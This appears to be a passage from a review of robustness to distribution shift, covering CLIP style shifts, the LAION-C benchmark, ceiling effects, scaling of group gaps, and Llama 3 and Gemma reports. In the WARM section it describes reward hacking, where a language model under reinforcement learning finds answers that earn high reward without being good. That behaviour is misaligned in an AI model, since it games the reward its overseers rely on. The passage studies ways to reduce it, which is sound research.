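Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness to new styles is largely an illusion. Their experiment supports this for renditions and a ViT-B/32. CLIP is still just as useful for classifying sketches, because it does that well.

Pre-training changes what many comparisons of robustness methods measure. PACS and DomainNet contain sketches and paintings, which CLIP already saw in pre-training, so fine-tuning CLIP on photographs and testing it on sketches mainly measures how well a method preserves what CLIP already knew. That is a good test of robust fine-tuning, but it provides little evidence of how the method would handle a scanner or a hospital's tissue stain that was absent from pre-training.

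König and colleagues cite evidence that language model developers increasingly choose training data that resemble benchmark tasks. One group of researchers fine-tuned all the models in a comparison on data for the test task, so that none had an advantage from earlier training on similar data. However, the comparison then measures how well each model adapts to the task rather than what it learned in pre-training.

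### New distortions for web-trained models

Another solution is to build tests from images that hardly occur on the web. The standard test of robustness to image damage, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur, weather effects and digital artifacts such as compression to ImageNet photographs. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, easily found similar images in LAION. They designed six stranger distortions, each at five strengths:

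- a mosaic of small pictures that together reproduce the colors of the original;
- horizontal "glitches" that shift strips of the image and its color channels;
- bent vertical lines in the original colors;
- overlapping geometric shapes that hide parts of the object;
- stickers showing pieces of other images;
- a checkerboard of light and dark squares.

They applied these to photographs in 16 broad classes, such as dogs and boats, and tested 58 models. The better models had nearly identical scores on a version of ImageNet-C with the same classes, but their scores differed widely on LAION-C. LAION-C is also further from LAION than ImageNet-C is, at about 70 compared with 40 on a standard measure of the distance between image sets.

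A distortion may make a test difficult by destroying the object, so difficulty alone does not show that the test is out-of-distribution. To check for this, Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on ImageNet training photographs with the same distortions. The last column of the table shows the points gained.

| Distortion | Before fine-tuning | After | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
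| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% | 35.4 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% | 42.4 |
| Glitches | 69.8% | 96.8% | 27.0 |
| Checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% | 9.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% | 25.4 |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% | 42.8 |

The distorted images evidently contain enough information for a model to score much higher. But the fine-tuned model may use cues that people would not, so its accuracy measures what a network can learn from these images, not what a robust network should achieve without training on them.

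Nineteen people also classified the images in a laboratory, in 11,400 trials, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The best model was about as accurate as the best person on mosaics, glitches and vertical lines, and much more accurate on the other three distortions. However, people were more accurate than every model on the strongest vertical lines. Models and people also tended to make different mistakes, so similar accuracy does not mean that they recognize objects in the same way.

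These results are more encouraging than those from the style-removal experiment. Li and colleagues tested much larger models that had also trained on ImageNet, and they altered ordinary photographs instead of using drawings. Large models may be good at ignoring unfamiliar damage to a photograph, while a small CLIP model is poor at recognizing objects in an unfamiliar style. The two studies differ in both model size and type of shift, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two.

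### How a ceiling makes gains appear to shrink

Old test sets can also understate the benefit of a robustness method when strong models approach the highest possible score. Gains in percentage points have to shrink, and the usual correction, measuring the share of errors removed, can shrink too. For example, if 5% of the images in a test have wrong labels, a perfect model scores 95%. A robustness method might correct 40% of the avoidable errors at every model size, but the share of all errors it removes would still fall as models improve, because wrong labels would account for a larger share of the errors.

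| Model | ERM | With the method | Gain in points | Share of all errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 55% | 71% | 16 | 36% |
| Medium | 85% | 89% | 4 | 27% |
| Large | 94% | 94.4% | 0.4 | 7% |

The method is equally effective on all three models, but by both measures it appears to have almost no effect on the large one. On a test with 10,000 images, the standard error of a 94% score is about 0.24 points, so researchers could easily miss the 0.4-point gain.

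Correcting for this requires an estimate of the ceiling. A model trained on the test domain provides a rough one, as in the comparison of CLIP methods by Teterwak and colleagues. The fine-tuned ViT-H provides one for LAION-C. A method that closed a quarter of the gap to that model would gain 10.7 points on stickers but only 2.4 on the checkerboard, even though it would be equally successful on both by this standard.

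Conversely, a test can be so hard that a small model only guesses. A method may then improve the model without raising its accuracy, and the gain seems to appear suddenly at a larger size. Khaddaj and colleagues found that the losses of guessing models still carried information, so reporting loss along with accuracy could reveal some of these hidden gains.

A new test such as LAION-C gives models room to improve again, but it won't stay new. Li and colleagues ask developers not to train on it, except for analysis, but images with similar distortions could still spread on the web and enter later training sets.

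### Whether scale alone closes gaps between groups

If ordinary scaling removes the gap between common and rare groups, large models may not need robustness methods. A falling loss on every group is not enough to show this. Suppose the loss on group $g$ follows $L_g = A_g C^{-\alpha_g}$, where $C$ is training compute. The ratio between a rare and a common group is then

$$\frac{L_{rare}}{L_{common}} = \frac{A_{rare}}{A_{common}}\, C^{\,\alpha_{common} - \alpha_{rare}}.$$

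In a hypothetical example, a model has a loss of 2.0 on a common dialect and 3.0 on a rare one. If both losses have a scaling exponent of 0.05, a hundred times the compute lowers them to 1.59 and 2.38. The gap shrinks from 1.0 to 0.79, but the loss on the rare dialect is still 1.5 times as high. If the rare dialect's exponent is only 0.02, its loss falls to 2.74 and the gap grows to 1.15, even though the model has improved on both dialects. The ratio between the losses shrinks only if the rare dialect has the larger exponent.

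There is no general rule for which group will improve faster. Kang and colleagues found that additional data stop helping sooner for some sources of text than for others, so groups are unlikely to all improve at the same rate. Pham and colleagues found that larger pre-trained models did better on the worst group in Waterbirds and MultiNLI. This shows that scale can help a rare group, but not that it removes the gap between groups.

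Training on more photographs did not close the accuracy gap on styles missing from the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained models on between 4 and 57 million photographs. On most rendition tests, the models at every dataset size reached only about 40% of the accuracy of a model trained on a random sample of LAION. They expect the same for larger datasets, but they used the same network, ViT-B/32, throughout.

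Models that started with more photographs needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions. A larger dataset may therefore reduce the number of examples a developer has to collect from a rare group, even when it can't eliminate the need for them.

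## What developers of large models report using

Technical reports from developers are another source of evidence, because they show which methods a developer considered worth using.

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, 2024) is more than two years old but covers a model with 405 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2025) and *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (Gemma Team, 2026) cover much smaller open models. These three reports are a small sample and do not show what OpenAI, Anthropic or the Chinese developers of the largest open models do.

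| Models | Parameters | Choice of training data | Weight averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 8B to 405B | Mixture tested on small models | End of pre-training and every stage of post-training |
| Gemma 3 | 1B to 27B | Rebalanced languages, less weight on poor text | Reward models and language models |
| Gemma 4 | 2.3B to 31B | Pre-training "similar" to Gemma 3's | Not mentioned, but post-training "similar" to Gemma 3's |

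In their accounts of pre-training and post-training, neither company describes Group DRO or any other minimax objective.

### Choosing the data mixture

Meta used small models to help choose its data mixture. It trained several of them on each candidate mixture and used the results to predict how a large model would do on that mixture. It then trained a larger model on the chosen mixture and tested it on important benchmarks. It also sorted web pages by topic and reduced the share of overrepresented topics, such as arts and entertainment. The final mixture was about 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text.

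Like DoReMi, this procedure uses small models, but Meta looked for good overall benchmark results instead of focusing on the worst domain. For languages, Meta weighed performance on English benchmarks against performance on multilingual ones.

Meta used small models to predict the 405B model's accuracy on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, and the forecast was only slightly too low. Each small model was trained with at most $10^{22}$ FLOPs, and the 405B model used 3,800 times that limit. Meta first predicted the 405B model's loss on the correct answers from its compute, then predicted its accuracy from that loss.

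An accurate forecast for one data mixture does not show that small models rank different mixtures correctly for a 405B model. Meta would have had to train a second 405B model on another mixture to check the ranking. Meta changed the mixture during the training run, adding non-English text, mathematics and recent web pages, and cutting data it later judged to be poor. The final model's performance is therefore not a clean test of the mixture that the small models favored.

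Gemma 3's developers reweighted the pre-training data by quality to reduce the amount of poor text. They also corrected for the unequal amounts of text in different languages. Both steps could help a rare group, but neither adjusts to the model's losses the way Group DRO does.

### A gain at 8B that disappeared at 405B

Meta published one comparison across model sizes that bears on distribution shift. At the end of pre-training, it lowers the learning rate to zero and gives more weight to high-quality data, a phase called annealing. In an experiment, it added the training problems from GSM8K and MATH to this phase. The 8B model improved by 24.0% on GSM8K's validation problems and by 6.4% on MATH's, while the 405B model's improvements were negligible.

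Adding data from the same source as the test is the most direct remedy for distribution shift, since it removes much of the shift. Meta concludes that the 405B model is good enough at reasoning and at learning from examples in its prompt to perform well without such data. Limited room for improvement could explain part of the result on GSM8K, where the released 405B base model scored 89.0%, but it is a poor explanation for MATH, where that model scored 53.8%.

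The result also casts some doubt on another of Meta's procedures. To judge a small, specialized dataset, Meta takes a half-trained 8B model and trains it on 40 billion more tokens, 30% of them from the new dataset. This takes less compute than running a full set of scaling experiments for every dataset. But if Meta had judged the GSM8K and MATH problems this way, it would have expected a benefit that the 405B model did not show.

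Meta also found that a change to the loss helped less as the data grew. Its reward model, which scores answers by how much people would like them, had previously used a loss with an extra margin term. This term called for a larger difference in scores when people strongly preferred one answer. Meta therefore dropped it for Llama 3. The margin term is not a robustness method, but developers rarely report abandoning a specialized loss because it became less useful with scale.

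### Averaging and new data in Llama 3

Weight averaging is the method from the robustness literature that appears most clearly in these reports. Meta averaged checkpoints from the annealing phase to produce the final pre-trained model. In post-training, it averaged models from experiments with different data or hyperparameters at three stages: reward modeling, fine-tuning on example answers, and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

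Meta describes post-training averaging in a single sentence and does not compare results with and without it or mention distribution shift as a reason for using it. Averaging takes so little compute that Meta could have adopted it for even a small expected gain.

Meta says it preferred simple methods, and it chose DPO over more complex reinforcement learning algorithms, which it describes as less stable and harder to scale. It also tried one of those algorithms, PPO, and found that DPO took less compute for large models and performed better. A robustness method that required training a second model, collecting group labels or optimizing an unstable objective would have been at a disadvantage even if it improved accuracy.

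Meta used new data to handle one kind of shift. As post-training changes a language model, its answers become less like those in the existing preference data. Meta therefore collected new human preferences in each of six rounds of post-training, and used mainly the newest data for DPO so that the training answers stayed closer to what the current model would write. This approach needs no special training objective, but people must keep labeling answers.

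### Weight-averaged reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, address the same shift by making the reward model more robust. A reward model $r$ learns from pairs of answers to a prompt $x$, where people preferred $y^+$ to $y^-$, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The reward model's scores then serve as the rewards in reinforcement learning. The further the language model moves from its starting point, the less its answers resemble the pairs that the reward model learned from. It may then find answers that get high rewards without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. Noisy labels add to the problem. For one well-known dataset, the people who labeled it agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time.

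The method fine-tunes $M$ reward models from the same pre-trained model, with different data orders and slightly different hyperparameters, and averages their parameters $\phi_i$:

$$\phi_{WARM} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i.$$

An ensemble would average the $M$ models' scores instead, at $M$ times the compute for each answer.

Ramé and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why averaging weights might be more robust than averaging scores. In a simplified two-layer model, let $p_j$ be the probability that a training run learns to use feature $j$. With many runs, an ensemble relies on the feature in proportion to $p_j$, and the weight-averaged model in proportion to $p_j^2$. The probability is squared because the feature has to be present in both layers, which are averaged separately.

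Suppose 90% of runs learn to reward summaries that cover the main points, and 20% learn to reward an accidental pattern in the training labels (both figures are invented). If the two features are otherwise equally strong, the ensemble relies on the first 4.5 times as much as on the second ($0.9/0.2$). For the weight-averaged model, the ratio is about 20 ($0.81/0.04$). But if every run learns to reward length ($p_j = 1$), averaging does not reduce that bias. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest that biases shared by all the runs might require invariance penalties or last-layer retraining.

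### How well the method worked

They tested the method on summaries of online posts. The reward models were small models from Google's PaLM family (PaLM-XXS), trained on summaries written by versions of GPT-3. The out-of-distribution (OOD) test had 92,000 pairs of summaries written by PaLM models. Averaging two reward models improved accuracy by less than a percentage point, from about 76%, and did about as well as an ensemble of the two. When a quarter of the training labels were deliberately wrong, the averaged model memorized fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble and did better on the OOD pairs.

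The effect on reinforcement learning was much larger. A language model trained with an average of six reward models won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. A small gain in accuracy could plausibly have this effect because reinforcement learning favors answers that the reward model overrates. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not improve the best result.

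A larger PaLM model judged these comparisons, and it had also labeled the training pairs. The 79.4% therefore measures agreement with that model, though earlier studies had found that its preference labels correlate well with people's. The ensembles had only two members because of limited compute, so six averaged models were not compared with an ensemble of six. All the reward models in the main tests were the same size, so those tests don't show whether the benefit grows or shrinks in larger ones.

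### From the experiment to released models

Google DeepMind later used the method in its released Gemma 3 models. According to *Gemma 3 Technical Report*, the reinforcement learning phase used improved versions of WARM and of WARP, a related method that averages the language models themselves. The rewards included scores from weight-averaged reward models trained on human feedback. This shows that a method designed for distribution shift was practical for models with up to 27 billion parameters.

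The Gemma 3 report doesn't show how much its improved version of WARM helped. Gemma 3's 27B model scored 89.0% on MATH, compared with 55.6% for the Gemma 2 model of the same size, but the developers had also changed the architecture, the data, the teacher model and the other rewards. The report doesn't explain how they improved WARM, and its ablations, experiments that change or remove one component at a time, mainly cover the architecture and vision.

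Ablating WARM would take much less compute than ablating a pre-training method, because Google DeepMind could start from the same pre-trained model and run only the reinforcement learning phase twice, once with a single reward model and once with an averaged one. It may have done this internally, but the published results do not isolate the gain from averaging.

For Gemma 4, it is unclear whether the method was even used. *Gemma 4 Technical Report* describes post-training as similar to Gemma 3's, except that it adds step-by-step reasoning before an answer, and mentions neither WARM nor WARP. But the report's core contributors include six of the seven researchers who developed WARM, so the omission doesn't show that they stopped using it. The report also mentions safety mitigations during training without explaining them, so it is unclear whether they included adversarial prompts.

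Gemma 3 is also weaker evidence for WARM than adoption by an unrelated company would be, because the two projects share staff, and researchers can easily bring their own method into their employer's next model. Meta's averaging of reward models is more independent evidence for the general idea, but Meta doesn't report a measured gain from it either.

### Robustness tests of finished models

Meta also tested its pre-trained models on altered versions of MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. It changed the answers' labels and order, the wording of the prompt, and the labels in the worked examples. One version replaced A, B, C and D with unrelated symbols, and another gave all four worked examples the same correct label. The models' scores changed little, and the 405B model's changed least. Since Meta trained all sizes with similar recipes, this is fairly good evidence that ordinary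 scaling improves robustness to such changes.

The Llama models had mixed results on tests that researchers had designed to be difficult. In one test, models must decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and some pairs share nearly all their words but differ in meaning, such as "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog". A model that relies on shared words, a classic spurious correlation, would fail on these pairs. The Llama models did not appear to have this weakness. However, they scored substantially lower on adversarial versions of question answering and mathematics tests than on the ordinary versions, both before and after post-training. Some of that drop may be because the adversarial questions are harder.

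These tests measure the robustness of a whole model, so they can't show what weight averaging or any other part of the training contributed. Overlap with the training data also makes some of the scores harder to interpret. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Meta classed 85% of the examples as contaminated and estimated that this raised the 405B model's score by about 14 points. Meta could not produce a useful estimate for MMLU because the measured overlap was too high. Familiarity with the questions may therefore account for some of the stability Meta found on MMLU.
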